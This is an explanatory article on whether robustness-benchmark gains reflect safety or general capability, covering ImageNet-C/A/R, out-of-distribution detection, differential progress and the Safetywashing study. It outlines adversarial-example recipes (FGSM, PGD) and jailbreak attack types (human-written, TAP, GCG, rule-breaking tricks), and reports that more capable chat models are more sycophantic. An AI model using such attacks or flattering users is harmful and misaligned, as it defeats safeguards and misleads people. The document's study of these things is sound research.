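# Whether gains on robustness benchmarks were safety progress or general capability progress

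## Robustness benchmarks and the question asked of them

A robustness benchmark measures how well a machine-learning model performs on inputs unlike the ones it learned from. The best-known examples test image classifiers, programs that take a picture and name the object in it. Most build on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs covering 1,000 classes such as triceratops, strawberry and radiator. Researchers train a classifier on one part of the collection and test it on photographs they held back. Its accuracy is the share of those photographs for which its top guess is right.

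The held-back photographs closely resemble the training ones, but a model in use may encounter fog, a dirty lens, a cartoon, or a kind of object that was absent from its training data. Researchers call this difference between training data and the data a model receives in use distribution shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gives the example of a cleaning robot that has found harsh materials useful on factory floors and could do a lot of harm with them in an office. The agenda also describes speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which do very badly on noisy speech and are often highly confident in their mistakes.

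Between 2018 and 2022, researchers concerned with AI safety built several benchmarks for failures of this sort. Dan Hendrycks, then at UC Berkeley and later at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, co-wrote most of the papers. Over the same years, ordinary classifiers were improving for reasons that had nothing to do with safety, and a better classifier should also make fewer mistakes on odd pictures. A rising robustness score could therefore mean that systems were becoming safer in particular, or just better in general.

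### Accuracy on shifted images

The simplest robustness tests keep the familiar classes but change the images. Every image still has a correct label, and the score is still accuracy or error rate.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 algorithmic corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's held-out photographs, producing 75 damaged versions of each. There are four families of corruption: noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. One image might show a toucan behind computer-generated fog, with a fog pattern unique to that image. Others imitate frost on a lens, the smear of a moving camera or heavy JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to test how a network handles distortions that are new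 to it. They note that people easily handle new distortions such as an unfamiliar Instagram filter.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gets wrong. The team downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes and discarded every picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, along with any for which it gave the right class more than 15% probability. For dragonflies, this filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925. A further cut, meant to stop any one kind of misclassification from dominating the set, left 1,452, from which graduate students picked 80 by hand. The team estimated that people classify about 90% of the images correctly. One image shows an alligator swimming, and in similar pictures classifiers have labelled the animal a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.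 Because the team selected images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, any other network's score partly measures how far that network shares ResNet-50's weaknesses.

ImageNet-R (R for renditions) tests how classifiers handle changes in style. The people who labelled the original ImageNet had instructions to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) instead gathered 30,000 images of paintings, embroideries, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions, again for 200 classes. They searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid crowd workers to keep the pictures that showed a lighthouse, and had graduate students check the labels. A cartoon lighthouse keeps the shape of a real one but loses most of its texture, which classifiers rely on heavily.

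ImageNetV2 was meant to have no distribution shift from the original ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) worried that a decade of competition on the same test images had produced models tuned to those images. They collected 10,000 new photographs by repeating the original process as faithfully as they could, with the same source (Flickr), uploads from a similar period and the same instructions to crowd workers. The photographs are typically unremarkable pictures of ordinary objects that could have been in the original set. Any shift came from small differences in how people selected the images.

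All four are static benchmarks. The images stay fixed, and every model faces the same ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Sometimes no correct label exists. If a user sends a selfie to an app that classifies food, every label the app can give is wrong, so it should decline to answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the more serious example of a self-driving car that should alert the driver and hand over control when it detects a kind of object that was absent from its training. Flagging such inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, though the name varies by research community, and several of the safety papers use "anomaly detection". "Open-set recognition" is nearly the same problem, but it also explicitly requires the system to keep classifying the known classes correctly.

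*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term "out-of-distribution detection", and the standard way of evaluating detectors, to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel were explicitly motivated by safety, since a diagnostic model that is confidently wrong gives the doctor no reason to step in. Their method is very simple. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into class probabilities that sum to one. They take the largest probability and treat a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. This works even if the probability is an inaccurate measure of confidence, as long as it is generally lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

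ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, contains 2,000 images that belong to no ImageNet class but that ResNet-50 assigns to one with high confidence. For example, it includes *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which has no ImageNet class, although triceratops does.

Accuracy is a poor score for a detector. If only one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. Researchers mostly use the AUROC instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one. Take three familiar photographs for which the classifier's top probability is 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, and three unfamiliar ones for which it is 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. Subtract each from one to get strangeness:

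| | Strangeness scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 |

The three unfamiliar inputs score 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and the three familiar ones score 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45. Pairing each unfamiliar input with each familiar one gives nine pairs. The unfamiliar input scores higher in every pair except 0.30 with 0.45, so the AUROC is eight out of nine, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

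An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be calculated without choosing an alarm threshold, but someone must choose one before the detector can be useful. In this example, a threshold of 0.25 catches all three unfamiliar inputs but also sets off the alarm for one familiar photograph. A threshold of 0.48 causes no false alarms but misses one of the three unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC also takes no account of how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so Hendrycks and Gimpel report another measure that does.

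### Small optimised perturbations

The last type of test involves an opponent. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by adding a barely perceptible change chosen to maximise the network's error. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after an alteration too small to notice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces it.

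Goodfellow and colleagues also supplied a fast recipe. Let J be the loss, the quantity that training drives down and that is large when the network is wrong. For each pixel value, compute whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise J. Then move every value by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The altered picture is x + η. In their ImageNet demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

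"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that such small changes can have a large effect because networks behave in a largely linear way, so small effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Changing each value by ε, in the direction that increases the sum, raises the sum by εmn. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With m at 0.01 and ε at 0.007, the sum rises by more than 10, although no single value has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. This test therefore differs from the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C, which are not chosen with a particular network in mind.

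Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average chance of a correct answer over the corruptions a system is likely to encounter, and adversarial robustness as its minimum performance, under the worst perturbation within a fixed size limit. Measuring the latter requires running an attack against each model separately, so a fixed set of images is not enough. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, ranks models by their accuracy under a common set of attacks called AutoAttack. Its leaderboard leaves out models that were not built to be robust, an omission *VanillaBench* aims to correct.

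### Robustness and monitoring as safety research

These tests don't have to be seen as AI safety, since many computer-vision researchers wanted classifiers to work in fog simply to make them better classifiers. The case for putting the tests under safety is clearest in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), an agenda by Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. It defines the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". It divides the field into four problems: withstanding hazards (robustness), identifying them (monitoring), steering systems towards human values that are hard to specify (alignment), and addressing dangers in how people handle the systems, such as cyberattacks (systemic safety). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this scope is wider than that of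 the 2016 agenda, which dealt more directly with alignment and robustness.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" bases its case for robustness on rare events. Even a simple object like a stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and drivers should sometimes ignore one, such as when it is printed on a shirt or a traffic officer is holding it upside down. Each case is uncommon, but mishandling any of them can kill someone. The paper also cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market conditions, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. It argues that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust, but only weak reasons to prepare for events outside anyone's experience.

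The case for monitoring draws on a comparison with nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, whose operators depend on early warnings. An anomaly detector could alert a human, trigger a fail-safe, or identify a new kind of misuse. It needs to catch most anomalies while raising few false alarms, because people stop responding to an alarm that is often wrong.

The agenda partly criticizes existing benchmarks. It warns against focusing too heavily on tiny perturbations, because someone disguising malware doesn't need to make it look almost identical to a harmless program. It also acknowledges that the performance of many systems depends largely on data and parameter count, which is close to what critics later argued. But when Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside restated the agenda for readers worried about existential risk, they insisted that robustness "is not the same thing as in-distribution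 accuracy", meaning accuracy on data like the training data. The agenda's general framing was still in use in 2025, when *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* paired individual causes of distribution shift with individual safety problems.

### General capability and differential progress

Judging whether a robustness gain was "really" a capability gain requires a measure of capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "general capabilities" for such things as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures general capabilities with a single score. For image models, the score is ImageNet accuracy. For language models, it combines results from 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The paper puts the benchmark results on a common scale and finds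 the weighted combination along which the models differ most, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's capability score is its total under those weights. Among chat models, the score captures about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results, so it is a fair summary, though it leaves a good deal out.

The idea of comparing safety gains with capability gains is older than any of these benchmarks. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but that people can influence the speed and order in which technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. In his view, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences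 against destructive nanotechnology should come before the means of attack become widespread. He considered developments that advance offence and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless they are made by countries "we identify as responsible".

Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom when they ask that safety research improve safety more than would have happened by default, and Ren and colleagues call such an improvement differential safety progress. On this view, a technique that raises robustness and general capability at the same rate resembles Bostrom's neutral case. The parallel is imperfect because Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, since it would help to reduce other risks. He therefore hardly supports the view that capability gains never count towards safety.

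### Three questions inside one

Whether robustness gains were safety progress or capability progress is really three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

Experiments can test whether scores rose because of robustness methods or because of scale, meaning bigger networks and more training data. For example, *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, holds the network fixed at ResNet-50, adds one technique at a time, and tests a larger network separately.

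A new training method can raise a model's score on a robustness benchmark without improving safety by more than it would have improved by default. Suppose a team invents a new way of distorting training images, and it raises accuracy on foggy and clear photographs alike. The method caused the gain, but the resulting model may be no more robust than other models of similar general ability. To find out, one has to know how robustness usually varies with capability across many models, and then check whether the new model is more robust than its capability would predict.

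Robustness scores may not measure the failures that matter. A network could do better than expected on ImageNet-C and still brake for a stop sign on somebody's shirt. Conversely, if scale alone made networks better at recognizing real stop signs, fewer people would die at junctions, even though this would not be differential progress.

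## The benchmark builders' view: progress is what exceeds the capability trend

By 2022, Hendrycks had been building robustness benchmarks for several years, and he was arguing that a higher score on one was not enough to count as safety progress. He made this case with Mazeika in "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", a paper for machine-learning researchers in general ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential). He also made it with Thomas Woodside in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts for readers who already took such risks seriously.

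Both works rely on the idea of a safety-capabilities balance, roughly how safe AI systems are for their level of general capability. On this view, safety research should improve the balance, and a method that makes models safer only by making them more capable leaves it unchanged.

### Why more capable does not mean safer

Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that intelligence often helps with safety. An agent that understands the world better is less likely to cause unforeseen side effects, and one that plans further ahead may avoid steps it can't undo. But the same abilities let a system do more damage, whether it acts on its own or is used by someone malicious. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a later textbook section, says that better reasoning helps a language model avoid harmful answers but may also make it better at deceiving people.

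Hendrycks and Mazeika connect this to an old philosophical distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, citing Aristotle and Hume. A brilliant and rigorous person may still be dishonest or cruel. Whether machines resemble people in this respect is an open question, but the argument requires only that some systems that matter can be capable without behaving well.

They have a second reason, which would hold even if capability were always good for safety. Many researchers already work on making models more capable, so any safety that comes with capability will arrive anyway, and a safety researcher who produces one more capability advance has changed little.

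Neither reason makes capability research bad, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that humanity will eventually need capable AI to reach its full potential. They discourage talk of "safety vs. capabilities" and would like safety and capabilities researchers to work together as security engineers work with other software engineers.

### Models A, B and C

"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" includes a diagram that plots a safety metric against general capabilities. Starting from an existing model, A, researchers can raise the safety metric without changing general capabilities, which gives model B, or raise both, which gives model C. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extra capability in model C a capabilities externality, after the economic term for a transaction's side effect on outsiders.

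The benchmark builders consider model C's effect on overall safety less clear than model B's, because greater capability can help or harm safety. They do not say that C is more dangerous than A.

Many researchers train language models on human feedback, rewarding the answers that users prefer, and describe this as teaching the models human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that users prefer smarter models, so this training partly rewards intelligence. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy (being right), calibration (having the right amount of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the model holds to be true). Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

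### The trend in anomaly detection

Hendrycks and Mazeika show the same distinction in real data on anomaly detection, their name for OOD detection. They plot several ImageNet classifiers by accuracy and by AUROC at detecting anomalies. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones tend to be better detectors. A line through the points, the capability trend, gives the expected AUROC for a classifier of any given accuracy. A method that only moves a model along this line makes it no safer than it would have been by default.

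If this trend holds, waiting for more accurate classifiers will improve anomaly detection only up to a point. When Hendrycks and Woodside extended the line to 100% accuracy, it reached an AUROC of only about 88%. At that level, a classifier that labelled every ImageNet photograph correctly would still give a random familiar image a higher anomaly score than a random unfamiliar one about one time in eight. To do better, researchers would need methods that raise AUROC at a given level of accuracy.

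The general point is plausible, because ImageNet accuracy covers only pictures that belong to one of the 1,000 classes. A classifier can learn to tell a triceratops from everything else on the list without learning to be unsure about a *Tyrannosaurus rex*. The exact figure is less reliable, because it assumes that the last few points of accuracy improve detection as much as the earlier ones did, and it depends on one set of anomalies and one scoring method. Other researchers have since tested the trend independently. Still, the argument would hold if the real ceiling were 93%, and would fail only if better classification alone could make anomaly detection nearly perfect.

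An example with invented numbers shows how the accounting works. Suppose that the trend is

AUROC = 48 + 0.4 × accuracy,

with both in per cent, so that perfect accuracy again gives 88%. Models A, B and C play the same parts as in the diagram, and model D is an extra case.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC predicted by the trend | Excess over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the starting point | 70% | 76% | 76% | 0 |
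| B: same network, better way of scoring strangeness | 70% | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| C: larger network, old way of scoring | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| D: slightly larger network, slightly better scoring | 75% | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

A leaderboard for anomaly detection would rank B, C and D equal. Measured against the trend, B's whole gain is differential safety progress, C's gain is none, and D's is half. In general, if a method changes the safety score by ΔS and the capability score by ΔC, and the trend has slope b, then

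excess gain = ΔS − b × ΔC.

Hendrycks and Mazeika have two standards, and model D meets only the first. They ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and they suggest a more cautious policy of avoiding capabilities externalities as far as possible. The cautious policy is easier to check. If ΔC is zero, the slope drops out of the formula, and a research team can show differential progress without fitting a line through dozens of other people's models. But a team following this policy would give up D, even though D is safer than its capability predicts.

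They sometimes describe the goal as a better "safety-capabilities ratio", adding "so to speak". Calculating this ratio literally would be a mistake. Dividing AUROC by accuracy gives 1.09 for model A and 1.00 for model C, which makes the larger network look worse even though both models sit exactly on the capability trend line.

### Two measurements for every safety paper

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers who propose a safety method to measure how much it improves their safety metric, such as AUROC or accuracy under attack. They also want researchers to measure the method's effect on something that tracks general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or an agent's score on Atari games, to see whether people could use it to increase those capabilities.

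Reporting both numbers is better than reporting only the excess over the trend, because a model can also rise above the trend by getting worse at its ordinary task. In the invented example, a model with 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 76% would score four points above the trend, but few developers would choose it, because it detects anomalies no better than model A and makes more mistakes on familiar images.

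The paper also includes a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", for researchers to fill in about their own work. In it, they play devil's advocate by naming a way the work could speed up general capabilities. They also answer whether, among people, the skill in question correlates with general cognitive ability or years of education. If it does, that is some evidence that the skill will improve as AI systems become more capable. People are an indirect guide to neural networks. Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, later measured such correlations across AI models themselves.

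### Verdicts by area

The fifth *Pragmatic AI Safety* post assesses, for each main area of safety research, how much progress in general capability helps with the problem and how much work on the problem adds to general capability. The two can differ. For example, better classifiers might detect anomalies better even if research on anomaly detection does nothing to improve classifiers.

| Research area | Does general capability help? | Does the research add to general capability? |
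|---|---|---|
| Withstanding attacks on image classifiers | Barely | Almost never; the main defence lowers ordinary accuracy |
| Withstanding automated attacks on text models | Barely | Not much |
| Withstanding adversarial text written by people | Barely | Apparently yes |
| Anomaly detection | Somewhat | Mostly not |
| Calibration | Often, though some methods hurt | Not by default |

Hendrycks and Woodside write that the problem of deliberate attacks is "barely helped by upstream capabilities", meaning advances in the general-purpose models that other work builds on. They note that no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is among the easiest tests of image recognition. The main defence is adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images at every step and the network learns from the altered versions. This makes the network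 less accurate on unaltered images. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96.0% to 87.3% and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 45.8%.

The blog post *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* questions this separation, objecting that making an image classifier robust to adversarial examples does not seem fundamentally different from making it a better image classifier. The post also records a reply from someone named Thomas, who says the two are anticorrelated because robust models tend to be less accurate. The CIFAR-10 figures support the reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a classifier that labels attacked pictures correctly is still doing a classifier's job on a harder set of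 pictures. This doesn't matter under the 2022 definition of general capability, which covers only typical tasks.

By contrast, Hendrycks and Woodside report that adversarial text people write by hand seems to improve general capabilities, though they don't explain why. A plausible reason is that people trying to fool a language model write sentences that expose real misunderstandings, so training on them teaches the model more about language. If so, whether robustness to attack counts as safety research depends partly on whether people write the attacks by hand.

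Most work on anomaly detection avoids externalities because researchers usually take a finished classifier and look for a better way to extract an anomaly score from it. The classifier's answers stay the same, so the result is a model B. But general progress sometimes makes detection worse. Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of mixup, a popular technique that trains a network on blends of two images.

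When measuring calibration, much can depend on the choice of metric. A common one, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what happens (one if the model is right, zero if it is wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. But the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, purely because the second is more accurate. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advise against using the Brier score as the main summary and prefer measures that compare stated confidence with actual success rates.

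Neither of the 2022 works has a separate entry for accuracy on corrupted or restyled photographs, which ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R test. Under robustness, they list only the problem of withstanding adversaries. Hendrycks and Woodside do say that Tesla is trying to make its systems robust with petabytes of task-specific data and still hasn't solved the problem. This is evidence that more data is not enough, but it doesn't show whether scores on shifted images rise faster than accuracy predicts.

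### Pretraining and self-supervised learning

Hendrycks and Mazeika include pretraining and self-supervised learning in their list of capability work that also helped safety. Hendrycks had published robustness papers on both in 2019, and most of the main results in those papers look like safety progress under the two-measurement test.

Pretraining means training a network on one large dataset before adapting it to a specific task. Other researchers had recently argued that it brought no lasting gain in accuracy over training long enough without it. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that accuracy on unaltered pictures was the wrong measure of its value. They trained a network under attack on a shrunken version of ImageNet, then briefly adapted it to CIFAR-10, again under attack. Compared with adversarial training from scratch, this raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 57.4% and left accuracy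 on unaltered pictures almost unchanged (87.3% to 87.1%), so the network corresponds to model B in the diagram.

Self-supervised learning gets its training signal from the data itself, without human labels. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) rotated each training picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the rotation alongside its usual task. The idea was that a network can recognise a zebra by its stripes, but has to learn something about shape to tell whether the zebra is upside down. Adding this task to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 44.8% to 50.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 0.7 points.

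They also tested the rotation task without adversarial training, on pictures with corruptions such as fog and blur. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.9% on the corrupted pictures and from 94.7% to 95.5% on clean ones. This result can look like model B or model C, depending on the scale used. In percentage points, the gain on corrupted pictures is almost six times the gain on clean ones. But the rotation task removed similar shares of the existing errors, about 17% on corrupted pictures and 15% on clean ones.

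The results under adversarial attack don't have this ambiguity, but the 2022 list still puts pretraining and self-supervision on the capability side because a method can leave accuracy flat on CIFAR-10 and raise it greatly elsewhere. Language models, for example, acquire most of their abilities through self-supervised pretraining on text. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether people *could* use a method to increase capabilities, and one experiment on small images can't answer that. Their test is only as good as the range of tasks on which researchers look for side effects. If a paper finds no change in accuracy on its own dataset, its method has passed a weak version of the test.

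Another result in the pretraining paper hints that the robustness gain came from more data, which also makes models more capable in general. When the team removed every class related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, accuracy under attack fell by only about one point. They concluded that training on more natural images was enough to increase robustness.

### Three objections

Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections to their policy. One is that some long-term safety problems can be studied only in more capable systems, so safety researchers have to help build them. They reply that researchers can already work on important, neglected problems, and that the rest of the field will supply the capabilities in time. This is convincing for robustness, because the 2019 experiments used modest networks and images 32 pixels wide, and nobody needed to advance the state of the art to run them.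 Hendrycks and Woodside complain that academics rarely study attacks on large systems because they lack the computing power, but access to existing large models would solve that. The reply is weaker for failures that appear only in very capable systems, such as strategic deception, because waiting for others to build those systems leaves less time to study them before they come into use.

Another objection comes from research groups who believe that they have the best motives and should therefore build powerful AI before less careful competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead. Even with one, they say, racing would not necessarily reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety. They reasonably put the burden of proof on the groups that want to race, but they don't consider who would lead otherwise or how that leader would behave, and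 the answer depends on both. Benchmark results couldn't settle the question either, since a group that accepts the case for racing has a reason to build model C even if all of its safety gain comes from capability.

The last objection is that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many companies had no credible safety effort at the time, naming Google Brain as a lab without a safety research team, and that the field should watch for false confidence later. They thus largely concede the objection for the future, and it applies especially to robustness benchmarks, because a rising score tends to reassure people. Their two measurements protect against this only partly. They would show that model C's better score came from capability, but not that a model like B had improved on a test with little bearing on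 real accidents.

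## The view that many robustness scores measure general capability

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to check whether a safety gain was anything more than a capability gain. Two years later, Ren and eleven colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, ran such a check on dozens of existing benchmarks. They found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability, so a developer could raise them by training a larger model. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, whether deliberately or by mistake. ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and coauthor Steven Basart had helped build, had one of the paper's highest correlations with general capability.

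### Ranking models by capability and by safety

The study covers 27 base language models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which were trained further to follow instructions. All have openly available weights, and the largest has 360 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Every model took the 12 tests behind the capability score. The team first rescaled the results on each test to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If z_ij is model i's rescaled result on test j, and w_j is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

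score_i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12,

where the squares of the weights add up to one and the weights make the models' scores differ as much as possible. This single total captured 78.3% of the variation among base models and 70.8% among chat models. The chat models' scores run from −7.56 for the smallest, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the average of the set, so a score means nothing outside it.

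The team next ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety score, after reversing some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 100%, opposite orders give −100%, and unrelated orders give a figure near zero. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of them have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Ren and colleagues call this figure a benchmark's capabilities correlation.

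Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores. If each more capable model scored only a tenth of a point higher on a safety benchmark, the correlation would still be 100%, though a company could claim little progress from so small a gain. The paper therefore says that a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when its score also rises steeply with capability.

As a cross-check, the team correlated the safety scores with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model. Where they had no published figure, they estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments). Among base models, compute and the capability score correlate at 96.5%, so a "more capable" model in this study is nearly always one trained with more compute. For image classifiers, the team measured capability by ImageNet accuracy.

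As an example of a high correlation, the paper cites the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that cover similar material. It treats anything below 40% as low. Among chat models, pairs of capability tests correlate at 67.5% on average. A stricter comparison is between each of the 12 capability tests and the total score. For chat models, these correlations average 83% and range from 61.5% for MATH, a set of competition problems, to 89.7% for a medical exam.

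### Robustness results

The paper reports eight main robustness results. The language figures are for chat models.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Ordinary language questions, altered to fool two older models | 65.5% | 69.2% |
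| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions, altered to fool newer chat models | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another language model has reworded | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | Harmful requests followed by an optimised string of text | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong | 97.9% | Not reported |
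| Gradient attack (PGD) | Photographs with small changes optimised against the classifier | −41.8% | Not reported |

In ANLI, the model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. ANLI scores correlate more strongly with the capability score than do scores on four of the 12 tests that make it up, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ANLI could therefore have been included as a capability test itself. The relationship is even closer for ImageNet-A, where ranking the 63 classifiers by accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

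These results contradict part of what Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022. They thought that general capability barely helped models withstand adversarial text written by people. The results on human-written jailbreaks fit that view, but the results on ANLI, which people also wrote, do not. Hendrycks and Woodside thought something similar about attacks on image classifiers, and this fits the results on the gradient attack, where more accurate classifiers tended to do worse.

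The paper's appendix reports results for RuLES, a benchmark that gives a language model rules to obey in 14 scenarios. Obedience has a capabilities correlation of 41.6% in the basic version and 16.1% when the user tries to trick the model into breaking the rules. This comparison is cleaner than one between ANLI and a jailbreak test, which differ in task, scoring and attack. The main difference between the two RuLES versions is whether the user tries to trick the model.

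Outside robustness, the results vary just as much. Scores for human preference and for avoiding common misconceptions mostly track capability. Scores on several social bias tests do not, and whether calibration does depends on the metric. More capable chat models are more sycophantic: they more often give the answer the user seems to want (−66.8%).

Ren and colleagues did not test OOD detection. They say they left out anomaly detection, along with several other areas, because it had no well-established benchmarks. This is a little surprising, since they cite OpenOOD, a benchmark for OOD detection, elsewhere in the paper. They also report no results for ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, so their evidence that static robustness tests for images measure capability comes only from ImageNet-A.

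### Fixed examples and optimised attacks

Ren and colleagues interpret the robustness results as a split between static benchmarks, where scores tend to rise with general capability, and "dynamic" attacks, where they don't. Someone picks or alters a static adversarial example because it exploits a weakness in one particular model. ImageNet-A photographs exploit the weaknesses of ResNet-50, and ANLI questions exploit those of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019. Later models have different weaknesses, so for them these examples are just difficult questions, which better models answer correctly more often. Ren and colleagues allow that such benchmarks may have measured something distinct from capability when they were new.

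AdvGLUE allows a direct test of this explanation because it has an unaltered counterpart, GLUE, a collection of ordinary language tasks such as judging whether a film review is favourable. AdvGLUE adds typos, swaps words, paraphrases sentences and inserts irrelevant ones, using alterations that fooled BERT and RoBERTa. On the parts of GLUE that AdvGLUE uses, the capabilities correlation is 61.7% before the alterations and 65.5% after them, so the alterations did not separate robustness from capability. AdvGLUE++, which targets the newer models Alpaca and Vicuna, has a lower correlation of 45.8%. Attacks designed for newer models may still expose some weaknesses that current capability scores miss, but one comparison can't establish that.

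A gradient attack creates new inputs for each model it tests, so if a new classifier lacks its predecessor's weak spots, the attack searches for others. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a step much like the one Goodfellow and colleagues described. It recalculates the direction that increases the model's error each time, and never changes a pixel value by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

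"Dynamic" describes the three jailbreak tests less accurately. They come from HarmBench, a collection of 410 harmful requests, and all three use transfer attacks, in which the attacker develops prompts without access to the model under test and then replays them on it. The chat models therefore faced attacks prepared in advance, as they did in AdvGLUE, but the correlations for the jailbreak tests have the opposite sign from those for AdvGLUE.

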